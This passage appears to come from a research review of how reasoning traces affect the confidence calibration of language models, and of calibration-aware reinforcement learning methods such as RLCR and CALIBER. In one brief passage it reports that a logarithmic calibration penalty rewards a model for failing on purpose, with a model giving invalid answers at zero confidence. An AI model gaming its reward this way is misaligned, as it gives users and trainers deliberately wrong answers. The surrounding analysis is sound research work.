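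The most useful result for overconfidence is that trace length adds information to stated confidence. A simple sum of the two had the best AUROC in 110 of 120 tests of the larger models. Devic and colleagues examined one model closely and found that trace length helped predict whether an answer was right even among answers with the same stated confidence. The model's stated confidence therefore didn't fully reflect how difficult the answer was to reach.

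### What a confirmed answer is worth

One reply to these counts is that a check can improve a model's confidence without changing its answer. This is correct in principle. Suppose an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, and a check never overturns a right answer but catches a share $d$ of wrong ones. If the answer survives, the probability that it is right becomes

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-d)}$$

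If an answer has an 80% chance of being right and a check confirms it, that chance rises to 89% if the check catches half of all errors, but only to 81% if it catches one in twenty. Confirmation should therefore raise a model's confidence much more on MATH-500 than on AIME, where few wrong answers were corrected. A model that becomes equally confident in both cases will be overconfident on the hard problems.

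Repeating the same derivation is an especially weak check. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B many times on MATH-500 and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical. The rate was 38% without thinking and 51% with it, and thinking raised the rate in all ten comparisons across two model sizes and five benchmarks. If even separate attempts often reach the same wrong answer, a second derivation within one trace is likely to repeat the error.

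Reflection can also lower confidence in an unchanged answer, and experiments support this. Calibration got worse when Yoon and colleagues removed alternatives and backtracking from finished traces. When Mei and colleagues had a fresh copy of the model carry out a review, calibration improved on average only if the prompt asked for flaws. Counting changed answers therefore underestimates reflection's effect on confidence. But the benefit seems to come from considering how the answer might be wrong, and most rechecks only go over the same result again.

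### Telling a wider search from a longer one

The counting methods suggest several signs that a reader, or another model, could look for in a trace:

| What to look at | Wider search | Longer but still narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers | New ones keep appearing | The same one returns |
| Abandoned candidates | The model gives a specific reason for dropping them | There are none, or they return without new evidence |
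| Checks | A different method, or a test against the question's conditions | The same steps again |
| Tasks with many answers | Later rounds add valid items | Later rounds restate the list |

Two traces with six candidates each can differ greatly on these measures. A trace that contains 12 six times has one distinct candidate and five repeated checks. A trace that contains 12, 15, 9, 15, 15 and 15 has three distinct candidates, two of which the model abandoned. The second trace's answer isn't necessarily more likely to be right, but the model had alternatives to compare and more reason to state moderate confidence if it couldn't rule them out.

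Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" is a poor substitute for measuring how often a model revises its answer. In Althoubi's data, the number of such words predicted correctness for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474 after removing the effect of trace length. *SELFDOUBT* instead compares the amount of hedging with explicit checking, to measure whether the model followed up on the doubts it expressed.

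Repetition may be a better sign of a wrong answer than frequent self-correction. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) controlled for length and found that repeated phrases were more common in wrong traces on one task but not clearly so on another. The density of self-corrections had no clear relation to correctness on either task.

For tasks with many answers, the simplest measure is how many new valid answers each further stretch of reasoning adds. In the timetable puzzles, a program can check each schedule against the rules without knowing the full set of solutions. If the model writes another 2,000 tokens and adds no new valid schedule, its coverage has not grown, even if it rechecked the earlier ones many times. The list may still be incomplete, because the model could have stopped finding new schedules when many remained.

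## How a trace makes its own conclusion look certain

After a reasoning trace, a high answer-token probability may only mean that the model is repeating the conclusion it has just written. Reasoning can therefore ruin answer-token probability as a measure of confidence even while it improves the answers. Stated confidence doesn't rise as automatically, and it is less clear how much, if at all, stated confidence depends on the trace.

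### Ten traces with two conclusions

Suppose a model writes ten reasoning traces for one question. Six end in answer A and four in answer B. At the end of each trace, the model gives that trace's conclusion a probability of 99% and the other answer 1%. Anyone who looks at a single trace sees a model that is 99% sure. Averaged over all ten traces, the probability of A is only

$$0.6 \times 0.99 + 0.4 \times 0.01 = 0.598$$

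In general, for a question $x$, a trace $r$ and an answer $a$,

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Answer-token probability is $p(a \mid x, r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given the question $x$ and the one trace $r$ that the model wrote. Agreement across attempts estimates $p(a \mid x)$, because each attempt samples a new trace. Agreement can therefore stay informative when answer-token probability does not.

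Entropy shows how much a single trace hides. The total uncertainty about the answer splits into two parts:

$$H(a \mid x) = H(a \mid x, r) + I(a; r \mid x)$$

In the example, the total uncertainty about the answer is 0.97 bits. Of this, 0.89 bits come from uncertainty about which trace the model will write. The other 0.08 bits remain once a trace is finished, and answer-token probability measures only those.

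Sampling more traces doesn't help unless someone compares their conclusions. If a researcher only averages the probability that the model assigns to each answer after the trace that led to it, the result for ten traces is still 99%. Sampling also helps less when the model answers without reasoning, because the token probabilities already describe the distribution that the answers are drawn from. Agreement among ten direct answers is therefore roughly a coarser version of the same measure.

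If a model concludes A in 60% of its traces, the chance that A is right may not be 60%. Agreement between traces is still useful because wrong answers tend to be less stable than right ones. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) tests this by cutting a trace partway through and having the model write the rest again. The model was more likely to reach its original answer again if that answer was right.

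### Vision models with and without reasoning

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this effect implicit answer conditioning. They studied it in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one example, a model gives a length as 3 inches when the correct answer is 2. The model makes the same mistake with and without reasoning, but as the trace settles on 3, the model gives that answer a much higher probability than it does without a trace.

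Four models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered questions directly and then again after a prompt to think step by step. One of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, was also compared with a version trained to reason. The questions came from four sets: general-knowledge questions about pictures (OK-VQA), expert-level exam questions (MMMU-Pro-Vision), mathematics with figures (MathVista), and photographs of cats and dogs to identify by breed (Oxford-IIIT Pet). The pet photographs were a control, since reasoning adds little to recognising a breed.

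Welch and colleagues used the prediction rejection ratio to measure how well confidence ranks the answers. If it ranks them well, discarding the least confident answers first lowers the error rate among the rest. The ratio is 1 if discarding in this order removes every wrong answer before any right one, 0 if it does no better than discarding at random, and negative if it does worse. To measure the model's self-reported confidence, they asked it whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "yes" relative to "no". To measure agreement, they sampled ten answers.

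Each cell gives Qwen3-VL-8B's result without reasoning, then with the step-by-step prompt, then for the version trained to reason. The last three columns are rejection ratios.

| Questions | Accuracy | Answer-token probability | Self-report | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79% → 76% → 77% | 0.71 → 0.23 → 0.12 | 0.71 → 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.26 → 0.22 |
| OK-VQA | 56% → 52% → 56% | 0.53 → 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.47 → 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.44 → 0.48 → 0.50 |
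| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38% → 46% → 57% | 0.45 → 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.41 → 0.11 | 0.11 → 0.43 → 0.46 |
| MathVista | 64% → 70% → 80% | 0.43 → 0.22 → 0.01 | 0.47 → 0.56 → 0.29 | 0.35 → 0.68 → 0.77 |

On MathVista, the version trained to reason was 17 points more accurate than the ordinary one, but its answer-token probability no longer helped identify the remaining mistakes. With the step-by-step prompt, this measure got worse in all 16 combinations of model and question set. So did a measure that samples ten answers and averages their token probabilities without comparing the answers, as we would expect from the ten-trace example.

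Agreement ranked answers better with the prompt in all 12 combinations outside the pet photographs. On the pet photographs, it ranked them worse for all four models, so Welch and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call agreement reliable across all datasets. Perhaps the traces there added variation in wording and description unrelated to how clearly the photograph showed the breed.

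The prompt improved how well self-reported confidence ranked answers in 6 of the 16 combinations and worsened it in 10. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the self-reports ranked answers worse on all four sets after reasoning training. Unlike token probabilities, however, they showed no systematic rise in confidence.

The calibration results differ slightly. With reasoning, the ECE of answer-token probability rose in 13 of the 16 combinations, while the ECE of agreement fell in all 16, including on the pet photographs. The ECE of the self-reports rose for all four models on OK-VQA, where reasoning made every model less accurate, and fell for all four on MathVista and MMMU-Pro-Vision. Agreement was still poorly calibrated on the hardest questions. Its ECE was 0.34 for Qwen3-VL-8B with the prompt on MMMU-Pro-Vision, so the model's ten traces often agreed on a wrong answer.

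### Removing the answer from the trace

If a trace inflates the probability of its conclusion by stating it, removing those statements should reverse the inflation. Welch and colleagues tested this on the 3,900 OK-VQA questions where Qwen3-VL-8B's trace contained its final answer. They replaced every exact occurrence of the answer in the trace with a mask token, then recalculated the probability of the same answer. Accuracy didn't change because the answers stayed fixed.

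| Text before the answer | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| No trace | 0.498 |
| Original trace | 0.141 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.475 |
| Trace with the same number of random tokens masked | 0.210 |

Masking the answer in the trace recovered more than nine tenths of the loss, while masking random tokens recovered about a fifth. This is the paper's strongest evidence, because the trace's length and almost all of its wording stayed the same. It also suggests that the rest of the trace gave the model little information about whether its answer was right, since the model ranked answers no better with the masked trace than with no trace.

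The result is less clear for mathematics. Masking the answer also helped, but masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, probably because a calculation stops making sense when some of its numbers are missing.

A similar pattern appears in unedited traces. The answer-token probability was higher when a trace mentioned the final answer more often, even among wrong answers. Agreement and self-reports were almost unrelated to the number of mentions. This suggests that rechecking can mislead, because a trace that confirms "12" five times raises the probability of 12 each time, even if all five checks repeat the same error.

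Longer traces, by contrast, were associated with lower confidence on every measure, after controlling for whether the answer was right. Welch and colleagues conclude that length doesn't cause the inflated confidence. The correlation alone is weak evidence, because hard questions lead to both longer traces and lower confidence, which could hide a small increase in confidence from length. Together with the masking experiment, though, it is good evidence that the stated conclusion causes the inflation.

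Welch and colleagues describe the added confidence as roughly equal for right and wrong answers. If it were exactly equal for every answer, the ranking of answers by confidence would not change. The ranking gets worse because the increase varies between questions for reasons that have little to do with correctness, such as how often the trace repeats the answer. The scores also cluster near 100%, where tiny differences determine the order.

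### Why confidence rises most on wrong answers

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, found the same inflation in text. They tested seven ordinary models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-4o, on MMLU, a benchmark of more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered once directly and once after at least three steps of reasoning, and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to the letter it chose. Reasoning raised that probability for every model, and raised it more when the answer was wrong.

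Wrong answers can gain more confidence than right ones simply because they start lower, even if models don't justify their errors more forcefully. Suppose a trace closes three quarters of the gap between the starting confidence and 100%, whether the answer is right or wrong. A right answer that started at 90% rises to 97.5%, and a wrong one that started at 60% rises to 90%, a gain four times as large. This is still a serious problem for users, because the difference in confidence that helped them identify the wrong answer has shrunk from 30 points to 7.5.

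Reasoning also changed some answers, so Fu and colleagues looked separately at the questions where a model chose the same option both times. Accuracy on those questions can't change, so any change in ECE comes from the probabilities.

| Model | All questions: ECE, direct → reasoned | Same answer both times: ECE, direct → reasoned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.06 → 0.21 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 → 0.38 | 0.22 → 0.29 |
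| GPT-4o-mini | 0.21 → 0.18 | 0.12 → 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.13 → 0.11 | 0.07 → 0.09 |

When the answer stayed the same, ECE rose for all seven models. Across all questions, it rose for five models and fell for the two from OpenAI, because their gains in accuracy outweighed the inflated confidence. The effect on unchanged answers was also much smaller for the OpenAI models, at two points compared with fifteen for Llama-3.1-8B. On subjects that need little reasoning, such as history and moral disputes, accuracy hardly improved and often fell, but the probability the models assigned to wrong answers still rose considerably.

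One of their examples doesn't fit the mechanism neatly. Asked which of four options is *not* a symptom of anaphylaxis, a model argued that all four were symptoms, then picked the correct option anyway. It gave that option a probability about ten points higher than it did without reasoning, even though the trace had argued against it. A stated conclusion can't explain this rise, so some of the inflation in confidence may come from having a trace of any kind.

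### Models that keep some of their doubt

The size of the loss depends on how developers trained the model. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) gave four vision-language models 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. Singal tested how well the entropy of the answer tokens separated false "yes" answers from correct ones. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all the probability on one answer.

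The AUROC was 0.899 for the ordinary Qwen3-VL-8B and 0.492, no better than chance, for the thinking version. But GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, which also reasons before answering, had an AUROC of 0.716.

Singal attributes the difference between the two thinking models to training that makes Qwen commit fully before it answers. Missing answers could also explain part of it, because Qwen's thinking version gave no clear answer to 22% of the questions, compared with 1% for GLM and none for ordinary Qwen. If those were the questions it was least sure about, the test excluded the cases where answer entropy would have been most useful. Each model made only 34 to 51 false "yes" errors, so the values are imprecise, but a drop from 0.899 to 0.492 is too large to be chance.

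Uncertainty that is missing from the answer can still show up earlier in the trace. Singal also averaged the entropy over all the reasoning tokens, most of which the model writes before settling on an answer. This gave an AUROC of 0.647 for Qwen's thinking version and 0.759 for GLM. On a small set of open-ended questions, the average over Qwen's trace scored 0.733, compared with 0.467 for the entropy of the answer. A user with access to token probabilities can therefore get some warning from a single trace, without sampling ten.

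### A theory in which the first guess never changes

Hiremath and Hiremath offer a theory of how the same kind of commitment could inflate stated confidence. In their lock-in model, the language model first guesses an answer, then writes reasoning conditioned on that guess, so the later text tends to support it. The confidence it states at the end increases with the share of the text that supports the guess. More reasoning therefore raises stated confidence without changing how likely the answer is to be right.

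Hiremath and Hiremath blame early commitment, as Guan and colleagues do in their cognitive-rigidity hypothesis. But Guan and colleagues see long reasoning as the remedy, whereas Hiremath and Hiremath see it as the cause.

The conclusion follows directly from the assumption that the guess can't change. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of first guesses that are wrong, $d$ the net share of those that further reasoning corrects, and $\Delta c$ the rise in average confidence. The overconfidence gap then changes by

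$$\Delta\text{gap} = \Delta c - \varepsilon d$$

The lock-in model sets $d$ to zero, so any rise in confidence must widen the gap. Suppose half of the first guesses are wrong and confidence rises by 10 points. With no corrections, the gap widens by 10 points. If reasoning corrects a fifth of the wrong guesses, the gap stays the same, and if it corrects half of them, the gap shrinks by 15 points. Whether longer reasoning increases overconfidence therefore depends on how often it corrects mistakes, and the theory assumes it never does. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that real models can revise their first guess.

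Strict lock-in also conflicts with the experiment in which models rewrote the rest of a trace. If every trace were bound to its first guess, the models would have repeated wrong answers as often as right ones, but they repeated wrong answers less often. A weaker form of lock-in is more plausible, since Wen and colleagues found that models are less likely to recover from a longer flawed beginning.

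Hiremath and Hiremath tested their theory on 47 trick questions, such as whether "all A are B" and "all B are C" together imply that all C are A. They prompted models for four different amounts of reasoning, but tested only Llama-3.1-8B with all four.

| Reasoning requested | Accuracy | Reported gap | Implied average confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 0.493 | 95.4% | 0.044 |
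| Light | 73.2% | 0.249 | 98.1% | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.336 | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.245 | 98.4% | 0.015 |

These data can't support the theory. ECE is never smaller than the absolute gap, so an ECE of 0.015 with a gap of 0.245 is impossible, and all the other rows have the same problem. The paper's main empirical claim, that calibration first worsens and then improves with more reasoning, depends on those ECE values.

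Only 574 of the 1,368 responses (42%) were usable. The researchers discarded refusals and answers such as "moderately confident", which probably removed many cases where the model was unsure, a bias they acknowledge.

Taken at face value, the gaps between confidence and accuracy contradict the theory. From no reasoning to heavy reasoning, average confidence rose by 3 points and accuracy by 28, so the gap halved. To raise accuracy that much, heavy reasoning would have had to correct a net half or so of the original errors, the opposite of what lock-in would predict.

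Hiremath and Hiremath also propose stopping the reasoning early once stated confidence exceeds an independent estimate of accuracy, such as agreement, by more than 10 points. In their results, the average gap was already far above 10 points with light reasoning or none, so this rule would usually have stopped the model at the first check and returned its overconfident answer unchanged.

### Whether stated confidence depends on the trace

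A trace affects answer-token probability by construction, but a model could state its confidence without using the trace much, relying instead on how hard the question looks or on a tendency to say 90%. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) provides evidence that stated confidence is more than a readout of token probabilities. A model's internal activations predicted the confidence it would later state much better just after the answer ($R^2$ of about 0.75) than just before it (about 0.2), and changing the activations before the answer did not affect stated confidence. The model seems to evaluate the answer after producing it, which would help explain why self-reports were not inflated in Welch and colleagues' experiments.

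*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that evaluation takes the trace into account, using the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-4B and a version with extra training to improve its calibration. One experiment replaced the description of the image, the reasoning or the answer with an alternative, and checked whether the distribution of confidence scores changed. The table gives the share of replacements that barely changed the distribution.

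| Part replaced | Original model | After calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that confidence is largely independent of the trace. Their figures support this for the description and the answer, but not for the reasoning. Replacing the original model's reasoning noticeably changed its confidence in about four out of five cases.

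The comparison between the two models is also uneven. The original gives one confidence score, while the calibrated version gives separate scores for vision and reasoning, and the researchers averaged the changes in both. If new reasoning rightly leaves the vision score unchanged, the average is only half the change in the reasoning score, which makes the calibrated model look less responsive than it is.

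Two other experiments examined the model's own traces. In one, the researchers blocked the model's access to increasing shares of its trace. Confidence fell modestly as they blocked up to 75% of the trace, then rose again when they blocked all of it. In the other, they compared confidence just before a phrase such as "wait" or "let me recheck" with confidence after the sentence that followed. The original model's confidence changed by no more than two points in 78.5% of cases, and neither model's confidence systematically fell. This agrees with earlier evidence that expressions of doubt in a long trace are often a habit of style.

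They claim that calibration training made the model rely less on its trace. They measure reliance as average confidence with the trace minus average confidence without it. Averaged over ten benchmarks, training cut ECE from 0.432 to 0.116 and this difference fell from 0.043 to −0.012. The difference is a poor measure of reliance because increases and decreases in confidence cancel out. A model that raised its confidence by 20 points after good traces and lowered it by 20 after bad ones would score zero if it had equal numbers of each. An overconfident model that correctly learned to lower its confidence after reading a weak trace would get a negative score.

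A better test used pairs of traces that were identical except for one planted error in the description, the reasoning or the answer. The error lowered the original model's confidence by an average of 5.9 points and the calibrated model's by 5.3. These drops are far too small for a user to rely on to spot errors.

These results seem to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' deletion experiment, in which R1-Distill became much more confident after the researchers removed alternatives, backtracking and hedging from its traces. They also seem to conflict with Podolak and Verma's finding that an outside model could recover much of the confidence signal from a trace. The models differ in size and training, and the edits differ too. Yoon and colleagues changed the character of the whole trace, while Yang and colleagues inserted a single error. Stated confidence may depend on whether a trace looks one-sided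 or exploratory, and depend little on whether its steps are correct. If so, a long trace with a wrong but tidy argument would still produce high confidence.

### Commitment to the answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will give or withhold its answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The model chose whether to answer in a separate step, after stating its confidence. For reasoning models, this gap appeared in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and the median gap in AUROC was 0.16.

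That difference alone doesn't show that the confidence is about commitment. If a model withholds every answer below 70%, its confidence perfectly predicts whether it answers, even if that confidence is an imprecise estimate of being right. The study therefore removed the part of stated confidence that answer-token probability could explain and tested what remained. In ordinary models, the remainder still predicted the choice to answer or withhold (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). In reasoning models, the study also removed the part explained by correctness, and about 87% of the power to predict the choice remained. This second result is less convincing because answer-token probability after a trace is a weak measure of the evidence for an answer.

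In the ordinary mode of Google's Gemma 4, the choice was largely settled before the model had to make it. A linear probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. If a trace strengthens a model's commitment to an answer, it could also raise the model's stated confidence. The study didn't vary the traces, so this link remains untested.

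### Cautious wording inside the trace

A reader sees how certain the trace sounds as well as the final number. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared how certain each step sounds with the model's internal confidence at that step. A language model rated the decisiveness of the wording from 0 to 1. The faithfulness score for a step is one minus the gap between the two values, so a step that sounds 50% sure when the internal estimate is 90% scores 0.6.

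One experiment compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. The trained versions wrote about nine or ten times as much text and sounded much less sure on SuperGPQA's difficult science questions.

| Model | Decisiveness of wording | Internal confidence: hidden states and tokens | Internal confidence: token probabilities only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary → trained | 0.80 → 0.46 | 0.84 → 0.89 | 0.74 → 0.79 |
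| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary → trained | 0.96 → 0.58 | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.91 → 0.82 |

Gani and colleagues conclude that reasoning training makes models sound more cautious without making them less confident internally. But both internal measures use token probabilities within the trace, and each step of a trace is easier to predict because of the steps before it. As in the ten-trace example, every token can be nearly certain even if a fresh attempt would have reached a different conclusion. The cautious wording could therefore reflect the model's chance of being correct better than the internal measures do, but Gani and colleagues did not check the wording against correctness in this comparison.

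They did use a measure based on resampling in their main experiments. The model rewrites each step ten times from the same starting point, and the measure is how often the new version is consistent with the original. Across traces, the decisiveness of the wording had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the measure based on token probabilities, but only 0.10 with the resampling measure. How faithful a model's wording appears therefore depends heavily on which measure is taken as its real confidence.

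The wording of the traces did not become tentative enough as accuracy fell. An eight-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 correctly answered 63% of competition mathematics problems but only 6% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The decisiveness of its traces fell only from 0.83 on the mathematics problems to 0.68 on the exam.

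## What training rewards, and its effect on confidence and coverage

Training can change a model's overconfidence far more than extra reasoning does. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers tends to push stated confidence towards 100%. Adding a penalty for miscalibration lowers it, usually with little loss of accuracy. Rewarding only right answers also often narrows the range of problems a model can solve when given many attempts, though researchers disagree about whether this can be avoided.

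### Why rewarding right answers doesn't constrain confidence

In standard reasoning training, a model makes several attempts at each question, a program checks the answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the expected reward is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

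The reward doesn't depend on the stated confidence $c$, so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns the same whether the model states 30% or 100%.

A calculation in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests that training a model to make right attempts more likely also raises its confidence, because attempts with higher confidence tend to be right more often. When they trained Qwen3-8B this way in its non-thinking mode, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of its ECE that comes from confidence bands where it was overconfident rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though the model also became more accurate.

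### A reward for honest confidence

Suppose the reward also subtracts the squared error between the stated confidence and the outcome. The expected reward becomes

$$p - \left[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\right] = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals the chance of being right $p$, where it is $p^2$. Because $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with an 80% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.64 if the model states 80%, and 0.60 if it states 100%. An answer with a 30% chance gets only 0.09, even if the model states 30%.

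Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call training with this reward RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They proved that the reward encourages both calibration and accuracy, and that not every standard penalty does both. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer earns $p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$ on average, which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 65%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns exactly 0, so below that threshold the model does better by failing on purpose. In a test where models had to predict random draws, the one trained with the logarithmic penalty gave invalid answers with zero confidence. It didn't collapse this way on ordinary factual questions, though it was slightly less accurate than RLCR.

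The squared penalty also shrinks the difference in reward between right and wrong answers when the model's confidence is low. At confidence $c$, the reward is $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, a difference of $2c$. On a hard question where the model states 5%, the difference is only 0.1, compared with 1 in ordinary training. A well-calibrated model might therefore learn less from its rare successes on hard problems, though this is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

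### Accuracy and calibration after training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed one or both relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained another copy on 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR models gave an answer, analysed their uncertainty, and then stated a confidence.

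| Training set | Reward | Same domain: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other domains: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | No training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
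| Mathematics | Right answers only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

After ordinary training on HotpotQA, the model stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every question. With RLCR, average confidence was roughly 35 points lower, within three points of the model's 62.1% accuracy. Accuracy was almost the same under both methods, so better answers can't explain the improvement in calibration.

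Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA, the training domain, because accuracy rose by 23 points, more than confidence did. ECE rose outside that domain, so the abstract's claim that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration is true only there.

RLCR's calibration carried over only partly to other domains, where its ECE was still above 0.20. The gain was also smaller with the newer Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was 0.36 with ordinary training and 0.23 with RLCR.

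### Replications and the cost in accuracy

Three studies from 2026 reran RLCR and compared it with ordinary training: Wang and colleagues' paper on confidence priors, *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues), and *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues).

| Study | Model and questions | Accuracy: ordinary → RLCR | ECE: ordinary → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 64.2% → 65.3% | 0.315 → 0.145 |
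| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, other domains | 43.9% → 44.0% | 0.515 → 0.312 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 70.6% → 68.2% | 0.199 → 0.159 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, programming | 58.1% → 55.3% | 0.182 → 0.075 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 7B model, mathematics | 78.9% → 78.6% | 0.211 → 0.092 |
| Finlay and colleagues | 30B model, mathematics | 83.3% → 82.6% | 0.162 → 0.029 |

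ECE fell in every comparison, but the effect on accuracy varied. Wang and colleagues and Fan and colleagues trained the same model on the same mathematics dataset, yet RLCR raised accuracy by about one point in one study and lowered it by more than two in the other, so details of the training setup probably matter. The largest drop was on GPQA's science questions, where Finlay and colleagues' 30B model scored 59.9% with ordinary training and 42.8% with RLCR.

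Ma and colleagues argue that the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict. If a model is overconfident, an update that lowers its confidence makes high-confidence attempts less likely, and those attempts are more likely to be right. This is compatible with Damani and colleagues' proof, which concerns the best final outcome, not each step towards it. Ma and colleagues' alternative, DCPO, rewards the reasoning tokens for correctness and the confidence tokens for calibration. In their own tests, it matched ordinary training on accuracy and greatly improved calibration. In Fan and colleagues' rerun on mathematics, DCPO preserved accuracy, but its ECE of 0.217 was no better than ordinary training's 0.199.

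### When stated confidence won't move

A calibration reward can also fail to change stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports an RLCR-style attempt with Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. Over 437 training steps, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The runs were only lightly tuned, so the method might still work on this model.

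Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns only from the confidence values it states during training. Before reinforcement learning, the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses. Wang and colleagues also prove that the update to any confidence value can be no larger than a fixed multiple of the probability that the model states it. If a model states 90% in 98 of 100 attempts, it rarely, if ever, states 40%, so training does little to reinforce 40% even when that answer would earn more reward.

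Even after RLCR training, Qwen3-8B's confidence changed little with the difficulty of the problems. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence values before RLCR. They sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and the response's correctness. The model learns confidence from all the responses but reasoning only from the correct ones. Starting RLCR from this model lowered ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other tasks, and accuracy rose slightly. The extra stage also lowered average ECE for the four other calibration methods they tested.

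Fan and colleagues found that some of the problem comes from having the model write its confidence as a single number. They took a model trained only on whether its answers were right or wrong, and replaced the number it wrote with an average over the numbers it might have written. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining. The model therefore still had useful information about correctness after ordinary training, as the earlier experiments with probes also suggest, but much of it was missing from the number it wrote.

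### One confidence before reasoning and another after

CALIBER trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, the model has seen only the question, so it can estimate only how often it would succeed. Afterwards, it can judge a particular answer. If the model gets five of eight attempts at a question right, the target for its early confidence is 5/8 in every attempt. The target for its later confidence is 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one.

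Choosing the wrong target harms the later estimate more than the early one. Squared error is lowest at the average outcome, so an early estimate trained on individual outcomes would still move towards 0.625, though with more noise. But if the later estimate were trained on the success rate, the model would get the most reward by stating about 0.625 even after a wrong answer, so it would gain almost nothing by noticing the mistake.

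Finlay and colleagues trained all their models on mathematics and judged CALIBER by its later confidence. The table gives ECE.

| Questions | 7B: right answers only | RLCR | CALIBER | 30B: right answers only | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.211 | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.162 | 0.029 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.400 | 0.130 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.418 | 0.144 | 0.111 |
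| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.942 | 0.437 | 0.399 |

The mathematics results probably look slightly better than they should, because the researchers used the same questions to pick the best version of each model. The other three sets are a fairer test, and CALIBER beat RLCR on all of them. CALIBER still has a lot of room to improve on SimpleQA, where both of its models answered only about 5% of the questions correctly, but their average confidence could have been as high as 35% for the 7B model and 45% for the 30B model.

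Swapping the two targets raised ECE on all three of those sets for both models. However, the researchers describe a 400-step warm-up for the swapped version, while the 30B CALIBER model had 100 steps, so the difference in warm-up length may explain some of the 30B model's increase.

The two estimates also show how much a trace changes the model's confidence. Outside mathematics, the 7B model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points over the course of a right answer and fell by 3.6 points over a wrong one, so reasoning moved confidence in the right direction, but only slightly. The vision-language model in Yang and colleagues' experiments was also only weakly sensitive to errors in its trace after calibration training.

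### Coverage over many attempts

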